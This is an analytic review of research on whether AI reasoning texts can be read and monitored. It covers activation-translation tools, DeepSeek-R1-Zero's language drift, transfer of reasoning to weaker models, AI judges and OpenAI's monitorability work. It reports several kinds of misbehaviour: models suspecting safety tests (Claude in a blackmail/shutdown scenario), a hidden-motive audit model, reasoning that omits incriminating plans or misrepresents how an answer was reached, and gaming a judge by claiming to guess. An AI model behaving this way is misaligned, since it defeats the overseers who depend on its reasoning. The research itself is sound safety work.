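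A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one fixed table of weights per layer to convert that layer's activations into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it mainly by fitting separate weights to different clusters of activations and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor results. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

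### What the translations revealed

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and AI auditors had to work out what it was. Auditors with the translation tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the data that had instilled the motive. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

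Anthropic also used the tool to look for signs that models recognised safety tests. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had a chance to blackmail him. In runs where it neither blackmailed him nor wrote that it suspected a test, the translations still included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another test, which checked whether Claude would do damage while writing code, translations showed such suspicions 16% of the time, although the model never wrote them down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

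If these figures are roughly right, they matter to anyone who relies on safety tests, because a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

### How to tell whether a translation is true

A high reconstruction score does not guarantee that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which phrases don't have their ordinary meanings. A description could also score well by summarising the text the model had just read, without revealing anything about its reasoning. The reconstructor can also learn to ignore a false detail, so that including it does not lower the score.

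The tool sometimes produces false details. In one case, it reported a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Anyone can catch such an error by checking the text, but if the tool produces a false motive or step of reasoning, there may be nothing to check it against.

Researchers can get around this by building in a known answer, as they did with the hidden motive. The result shows that the tool can find real motives but usually misses them. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden motive. If the tool finds real motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the probability of a motive only from 50% to 46%. Other motives may be easier or harder to find than this one, but finding nothing is clearly weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

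Another check is to run the translation tool on a network whose weights are random, where there are no motives to find. If the tool finds some anyway, it is no use. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods for interpreting AI produce plausible explanations of such networks. They compare this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

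The figure for real conversations, below 1%, is a partial check of this kind, since it shows that the tool does not report suspicion everywhere. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of a language model, so if it infers from the numbers that the scene involves an engineer, a shutdown and a convenient secret, it might add the suspicion itself. The 16% and 26% are therefore better read as signs that models often suspect a test than as exact rates.

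The most convincing check is to change the network as the translation suggests and see whether its behaviour changes to match. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", translations show that it plans to end the next line with "rabbit". By tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had already found the same plan, which was present before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. The two models differ, so this doesn't prove that the translation of Opus 4.6 is right, but it makes the translation much more credible.

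Such experiments take work. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many of the tool's translations, rather than relying on single statements, and try to confirm them by other methods. Reading every translation is impractical because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per translation, translating one activation for each token of a 1,000-token reasoning text would produce 300,000 tokens, roughly the length of two long novels.

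## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained only for right answers

A model's reasoning text is still the easiest place to look for how it reached its answer, because a network's internal numbers are laborious to interpret. But that text may become hard to read if training takes no account of the wording. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model this way and released it in January 2025 as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

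### Training without worked examples

Developers usually trained a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained only to predict text.

The prompt included a short instruction to put the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Training used two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was for a correct final answer, which for programming problems meant code that passed a set of test cases. The format reward was for using the markers, and neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

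The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others by computing its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then without the format reward the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole text of an attempt, so if a right attempt contains a clever step, a pointless detour and a stray Chinese word, training makes all three more likely.

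DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek counted only the most common of its 16 answers to each problem. Human competitors averaged about 38%.

The reasoning text grew longer throughout training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens per answer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Both length and accuracy jumped after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. The model also checked itself more. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, words such as "mistake", "however" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and "wait" became common only after step 8,000.

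R1-Zero had still learned a lot from human writing, because its base model was trained on many mathematical texts from the web. Some of those web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero started from ordinary language and gradually departed from it, but some of its text remained easy to follow. In the middle of an algebra problem, for example, it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here".

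### Why the wording drifts

Under outcome training, wording that helps the model reach right answers becomes more common, whether or not a person can read it. Wording that doesn't affect the answers can change by chance. DeepSeek mildly penalized the model for straying from a reference copy, but replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point in small stages. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment in school mathematics showed a similar loss of readability.

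A penalty on length would probably make this worse. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for every token, and a step takes 40 tokens in full sentences but 8 in abbreviations that only the model understands. If both versions lead to the right answer, the abbreviated one earns 0.0032 more, and training favours it. Models can use such text. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but models could use about as well as the original.

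Sullivan and Koller also analyse drift mathematically. For each question, they compare the model with what people would write:

drift = sum over all texts of P(text) × ln[P(text) ÷ M(text)],

where P is the probability that a person would write a given piece of reasoning and answer, and M is the probability that the model would. They then average over questions. The drift is zero if the two always match, and large if the model hardly ever writes things that people often write. They prove that outcome training sets no upper limit on drift, since the reasoning text can move arbitrarily far from human writing without any loss of reward. Training on a fixed set of written examples does set a limit, because a model that drifted too far would predict the examples badly.

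They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers therefore can't make reasoning text easier to monitor without harming performance. That doesn't follow, because their measure also counts becoming more accurate as drift. Suppose people answer a question rightly 90% of the time and wrongly 10% of the time, always in the same plain sentences. A model that uses the same sentences but errs only 1% of the time has a drift of

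0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 0.14.

If it errs once in a million times, the drift is about 1.06. The drift grows without limit as errors become rarer, even though a person could read every word.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, if a model kept the human reasoning but gave right answers, its words would have to mean something different. But the model could write, in plain language, a correct argument that people seldom think of. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether readability has to suffer, or by how much.

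### Drift in small models

To see whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school word problems. They used outcome training in five runs of each model and written solutions in five others. They then gave three other small models the first part of each reasoning text, without the question, and had them predict the trained model's answer. The predictions should match that answer more often when the text is easier to follow.

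For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse on the texts from outcome training, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. The base Qwen model could already solve about 61% of the problems, while Llama and Gemma could solve less than 10%. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning, not when training mainly draws out what it can already do. If so, drift should be worst on the hardest problems, where people most need help following the reasoning. But the evidence is limited to three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems.

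The Llama and Gemma models trained on outcomes were also bad at reading one another's text, even when they differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each training run had apparently changed the model in a different way. A developer therefore can't assume that a closely related model will understand text that people find obscure.

Some of this drift is hard to notice. One text from a trained Llama model mixed up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, though every word was ordinary English.

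### DeepSeek's remedy

DeepSeek's next model, R1, was meant to be readable as well as capable. The researchers collected thousands of R1-Zero's reasoning texts that had led to right answers and were reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on these examples and then resumed outcome training with an additional reward:

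language reward = (words in the target language) ÷ (all words in the reasoning text).

A text of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language gets a language reward of 0.95. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards, so a right answer still counted for much more than a few stray words. But when all 16 attempts are right, they get the same accuracy reward, and the language reward can determine which become more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then turns even small differences in the language reward into substantial advantages.

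To test how this reward affected the model, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the share of words in the target language stable, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Math scores were comparable, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek plotted the scores as curves and did not state the size of the drop. The test also used a much smaller model than R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

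The scores of the full-size models at each stage of training give a rough idea of the cost of the whole remedy. (CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.)

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Outcome training only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
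| R1 Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| R1 Dev2 | Outcome training with language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, including general tasks | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| R1 | Further reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Training on the readable examples seems to have lowered performance a lot at first. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later training recovered that loss, and the final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions. But it remained 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4 behind on the science questions. Readability may have caused part of this gap, but R1-Zero also had a longer run of outcome training and was allowed longer texts, so the table doesn't show whether it did.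 The extra stages used about 46,000 graphics-processor hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, although much of the time in those extra stages went to general abilities.

Even with the language reward, Dev2's output was sometimes chaotic, so the researchers removed texts with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before using it to train the next version. The remaining solutions to mathematical problems still averaged about 6,100 tokens.

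### Forcing a model to keep to one language

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured more directly how restricting a model to one language affects its accuracy. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that switched language in 77% of its answers to Chinese questions. To keep the model in one language, they prevented it from generating tokens from the other. Forcing it to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on 500 math problems by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

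Some of the switches were useful. In a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which takes one token. The two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous, since one can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined". The model also switched languages for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", and when it was stuck and started again in English.

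A language reward would probably lower performance by less than 5.6 points. The researchers imposed the rule on a model that had already learned to mix languages, whereas a model trained with a language reward has time to adapt. They acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself do some harm.

On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict whether a language switch would help, and used it to allow or prevent switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the mathematical problems and by 2.9 on the exam questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1. So some switches help and others hurt, and the model is not especially good at switching only when it helps.

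How much accuracy is lost by making reasoning readable also depends on the language. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a clear drop in accuracy when models reason only in Korean. Models usually did best when they reasoned mainly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning in the user's language is easier to audit but less accurate, especially for languages with little training data.

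Li and colleagues also found evidence for the mechanism when they followed another model through outcome training. The model mixed languages more as training went on. Among its attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages tended to be more accurate, so GRPO made mixing more likely. The researchers call the link between mixing and outcome training preliminary because the models they compared also differed in other ways.

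One of their results seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero switched language in 11% of its answers to Chinese questions, while R1 did so in 27%, despite the language reward. They suggest that the difference may arise because they ran the models by always taking the most likely token. It may also be partly because DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the target language rather than a low number of switches. R1 did better by that measure, with 0.4% of its tokens in the other language, compared with 0.8% for R1-Zero.

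Both shares are tiny and would hardly trouble someone who reads English and Chinese. Other readers could have the text translated, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's. Mixed languages are therefore a fairly mild form of illegibility, and it is encouraging that DeepSeek could reduce them so easily. Words that have changed their meaning are harder to deal with. A text gets the full language reward if every word is English, even if the sentences make no sense.

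### How readable newer models are

Sullivan and Koller reproduce such a text from OpenAI's GPT-5, which the evaluation group METR had tested. It contains the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a plan to write the final code. The words are nearly all English, but a reader can't tell what they contribute.

Illegible reasoning may be less common than it first appeared. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer, while Claude models were more legible. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with Jose's code but used a different company to run the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no text scored above 5, whereas 20% had scored 7 or more in the original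 test. R1's share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29%. The gibberish had probably come from a faulty installation of the model, and Jose agreed that his paper did not support some of its claims.

The new result fits the high legibility scores that Emmons and colleagues gave R1. It isn't evidence that R1-Zero's reasoning is legible, because the blogger didn't test that model. Text that looks ordinary may also be of little use to its reader. Roytburg and colleagues found that texts from the best-performing models were among the least helpful to weaker models.

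Outsiders often can't check the reasoning of newer models. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3 when reasoning?*, its Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, so users can learn little about how readable the original was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because the model is less likely to write down incriminating information, which is a different problem from unreadable wording.

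Users also complain about the prose models write for them. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", the idiosyncratic style of Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means only owners can merge. People have built translators for such sentences.

### Rewarding readability without judging content

Many researchers worry that rewarding reasoning text for looking good will teach models to write what looks good rather than what is true. One reply is that developers can reward readability without judging content. DeepSeek's language reward does this by counting words regardless of their meaning. A model that plans to cheat gets the same language reward whether it writes the plan in plain English or leaves it out.

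DeepSeek did not always keep to this principle. When it trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. When it trained R1 to be harmless, it scored the reasoning as well. Scoring the reasoning could train the model to leave harmful thoughts out of the text even if they still influence the answer, though DeepSeek doesn't report whether this happened.

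The rewritten examples changed the model's pronouns as well as its language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. The researchers warn that this style may elicit "unwarranted trust", and that its vividness mainly reflects their design choices. A reader who finds R1's reasoning candid is therefore responding partly to a style DeepSeek chose to appeal to users.

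## Reasoning texts given to weaker models and to people

Researchers have tested how useful reasoning texts are to readers by having weaker models finish or check them, and by asking people which sentences mattered.

### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether strong models show enough of their work for a weaker model to build on. They had 12 open models answer 7,033 questions, producing 84,396 reasoning texts. The questions were 5,000 competition problems from the MATH set, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

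They cut texts into prefixes, each three sentences longer than the last. They gave each prefix and the question to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue the reasoning and answer. On their own, the small models got 20% to 27% of the questions right, about the rate expected from guessing on the multiple-choice sets.

First-order transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all prefixes, from the shortest to the full text. For example, if the prefixes cover 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a text and a small model fails only with the first, the text scores 0.75.

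A strong model could get a perfect score by stating the answer in its first sentence, so the researchers added a second-order measure. For each text, they note the prefix with which the small model first succeeds. If p is the share of texts for which this happens at a given length, then

second-order utility = −(sum of p × ln p over all lengths) ÷ ln(number of lengths).

Here are some invented results for sets of four texts, assuming that a small model keeps succeeding once it has succeeded.

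| First success in each of the four texts | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The second-order measure doesn't quite show whether help is spread evenly through a text, as it is meant to. In each of the four texts in the second row, the small model goes from failure to success at a single point, yet the score is the highest possible because that point differs from text to text. The first-order measure is easier to interpret.

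### Do better models write less helpful texts?

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and its first-order transfer utility (−0.37 after controlling for length). They conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least helpful texts, but their rankings only partly support this.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank (1 = most helpful) | Length rank (1 = shortest) |
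|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B fits the claim, since it is the most accurate model and ranks 11th of 12 for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, rank first and third for transfer. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer is only about −0.17 across the 12 models in the table, and about +0.3 without the two GPT-OSS models.

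The reported figure of −0.39 includes each model three times, once for each set of questions. The researchers' 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 is much too narrow for a claim about models in general. Even if the 36 data points were independent, the interval would run from about −0.64 to −0.07.

A limit on length may also have distorted the result. The researchers allowed each model 8,192 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions and got only 29% of them right, so it probably often reached the limit. Such a limit lowers the measured accuracy of wordy models, which tend to write the more helpful texts. Together these effects would produce a negative correlation between accuracy and helpfulness even if better reasoners wrote just as helpfully. Controlling for length should remove some of this distortion, but perhaps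 not all.

Length predicts transfer better than accuracy does, with a correlation of +0.68. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B used 1,262 tokens on average and Kimi-K2-Thinking used 4,987. A short text can leave out steps that a strong model doesn't need to write down but a weaker one can't fill in. Wordy models might also have an unfair advantage if they state the answer early and then recheck it at length. When the researchers excluded every prefix that already contained the right answer, the rankings stayed much the same.

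The study leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose full reasoning texts are not public. It also measures transfer only on the 1,761 problems that all the large models solved, which are a quarter of the total and presumably the easiest. The ranking could be different on hard problems, where people most need help following the reasoning.

### Catching mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues also gave small models complete texts and asked whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the wrong texts were natural failures on problems that most of the large models got wrong. The researchers made others by having Gemini 2.5 Pro insert an error into a correct text and carry it through to a wrong answer.

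Phi-3-Mini solved only 21% of the MATH problems by itself, but it was good at checking solutions to them. It scored 0.87 on texts with inserted errors and 0.79 on natural ones. The score averages the share of wrong texts rejected and the share of correct texts accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. Models can therefore sometimes check reasoning they could not have produced. The smallest checker, Llama-3.2-1B, did little better than guessing on any of the three sets.

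On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was better at checking texts from models with high transfer utility. It caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural errors and 73% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The share of its rejections that were justified also correlated with transfer utility, at 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though controlling for length reduced the second figure to 0.48. On the LSAT puzzles with inserted errors, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on texts from models with higher transfer utility, but it didn't catch more errors.

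On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Phi-3-Mini rejected none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's wrong texts and under 3% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 25% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The researchers attribute this to small models not knowing the facts needed to check graduate-level science. If so, a thorough text may do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing to a reader who can't check the facts.

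Ordinary training probably won't make texts more helpful in this way. The researchers tested three reward models, which developers use to score a model's output during training. On problems that every large model had solved, the reward models' scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility. Developers who want checkable texts would have to reward checkability directly, for example by training a model against a weaker checker.

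### Which sentences people think mattered

Small models may not be good stand-ins for human readers. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a model relied on when it wrote a later one.

The researchers took texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school math problems. To find out whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not change the result. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted one.

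Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the later sentence if deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the changed sentence. The best scorers earned a bonus.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a technical background or experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions, so pooling people's answers helped a little. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so some of that gap may come from the particular questions chosen.

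The correct answers can be odd. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model went on to write about what it should find first. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that repeats the 60 metres from the problem.

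Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use their reasoning texts. But someone who picks the sentence about 60 metres may well be right about what supports the calculation, even though deleting it changes nothing because the model can still read the figure in the problem. Deleting the remark about going step by step changes the next sentence, but probably not the answer. The study is good evidence that people can't predict how edits change a model's wording, but weaker evidence that they can't follow the argument. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them, so the models may hardly have needed the text.

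Du and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by measuring how much each step changes the chance of reaching the final answer. In a small Qwen model's solutions to math problems, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed that chance, and such steps were more common on harder problems.

This measure gives no weight to a step that a model would almost always write, even if the argument depends on it, so a reader can be right to call such a step logically essential.

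In one experiment, however, the reasoning text seems to have had little effect on the model's answer when the prompt suggested one. Du and colleagues gave a small model accounts of everyday conflicts and asked whether people were in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its texts contained at least one step that clearly affected the verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its texts contained such a step. In most of these cases, the model had already settled on its verdict, so its text would give readers a false impression of how it had decided.

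### Useful to models, tiring for people

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what helps a model learn with what people find clear. They trained four small models to answer questions about which facts held true at the same time. The training examples came with one of four kinds of reasoning:

- DeepSeek-R1's original text
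- a summary of that text by GPT-4o-mini
- an explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- a correct derivation that a simple program produced by extracting the relevant facts

DeepSeek-R1's original texts produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's derivations were among the least useful.

The researchers then showed the texts to 100 people, 25 for each kind, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The order was nearly reversed. When people rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, the original texts scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's derivations 4.84. People also found the original texts much more mentally demanding, rating them 4.65 for mental effort, compared with 2.31 for the derivations. A third rating, which the researchers call faithfulness, is narrower than faithfulness as defined here. It covers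 whether a text has gaps and agrees with the facts in the question, but not whether it reports what produced the model's answer.

These ratings don't test understanding, because nobody had to find a mistake or answer a new question. Each question also took only one or two facts to answer, so a human reader didn't need most of a long text. On a difficult proof, people might prefer the long version to a summary that skips the hard part.

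Bhambri and colleagues suggest that developers let models reason however works best and produce separate explanations for users. People would find these explanations easier to read but would be less likely to notice where the reasoning went wrong, because an explanation can leave out a detour or guess that the answer depended on.

### Scoring with an AI judge

Human studies are slow and expensive, so developers would like an automatic score. Emmons and colleagues wrote instructions that an AI model can use to grade any reasoning text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether all the necessary reasoning is there). The instructions include example grades for a simple problem, finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

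| Reasoning text before the correct answer, 5 | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation, naming the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story in which the numbers appear as clouds | 2 | 2 |
| Full calculation, then a made-up law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

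The last text gets full marks even though it ends by arguing for the wrong number, because the scores are meant to reveal unreadable or missing reasoning. A text on a multiple-choice question also gets full coverage if it says the model guessed. The researchers acknowledge that a model could exploit this by working out the answer internally and claiming to have guessed.

The researchers tested the judge by damaging good texts on purpose. Encoding a text or rewriting it in an invented language cut its legibility score to half or less. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility, so the judge can detect obvious damage. With a different judge, most scores hardly changed, though one model's legibility fell from 97% to 94%.

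The near-perfect scores that Emmons and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with the other studies' results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% for legibility, while the people in Bhambri's study rated its texts only about 60% of the way up their scale. The two studies used different questions and scales, but the judge that gave the 99% was also an AI, which doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long text. GPT-OSS-120B scored 97% for coverage, yet small models got little help from its texts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, may fill in missing steps itself and so not count them as missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge in principle that the judge's ability determines which steps a text can skip without losing marks.

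A developer can still use the scores to see whether a change in training has made a model's texts much worse. The researchers advise against training on the scores directly, since a model might learn to get higher scores from the judge without writing better texts.

### A smaller model that writes more

If terse texts are the problem, a developer could use a less capable model that has to write down more of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests this idea. The researchers trained a series of models, varying the computation used in initial training by up to a factor of about 100. They gave every model the same kind of reinforcement learning and ran each with shorter and longer reasoning.

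They measured monitorability, which is how well a second AI model, the monitor, can predict whether the first model did something, such as rely on a hint or cheat. The score is the share of cases with that behaviour that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

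OpenAI found that a small model with long reasoning can be about as capable as a larger one with short reasoning, and easier to monitor. This is likely because a larger model does more computation per token and can leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

The extra computing cost depends on the two models. The work of generating text is roughly

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens).

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 20 billion needs 8,000. The small model then uses 1.6 times as much computation. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, it would use less computation than the large one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's chart shows different multiples for different comparisons. A developer could instead use the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the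 small one but harder to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" both for the small loss of capability from choosing the small model and for the extra computation.

The evidence is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The researchers measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, and did not count how long users wait. The trade also works only where a small model can match the large one, so it may not help with the hardest problems.

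Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model about its answer afterwards, for instance whether it used a hint, and have the monitor read the new reasoning along with the original. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies to the user.

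OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs and saw no serious decline. That result is a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has since proved harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimization pressure on reasoning texts and has promised to publish monitorability results for new frontier reasoning models.

All of these results concern AI monitors, which can read long texts quickly. In the invented example, a person reading at an ordinary pace would need about three minutes for the large model's 1,000 tokens and about 24 minutes for the small model's 8,000.

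## Models that reason without writing words

Reasoning text is most informative when the model had to write it to reach its answer. Today's models still mostly need to write out their reasoning on hard problems, because of how information travels through the network.

### Why ordinary models have to write

A model's layers run in a fixed order. At each layer, attention can fetch internal numbers from earlier tokens, but only numbers the layer below computed. Information therefore moves only up the stack, and it gets back to the bottom only as a written token. A model with 60 layers can carry out only 60 layers' worth of dependent steps before it has to write a result as a token, however long the prompt is.

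Some tasks fit within this limit at any length. Attention can average over a whole prompt at once, so estimating the share of red cards in a list takes few layers even if the list is long. Tracking a ball under five cups as they are swapped is harder, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But longer lists need more rounds, and the network can't add layers to run them.

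The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved general results of this kind in 2023 and 2024 for transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, assuming that the internal numbers have limited precision. In a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve. Writing tokens lets it solve more problems. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the length.

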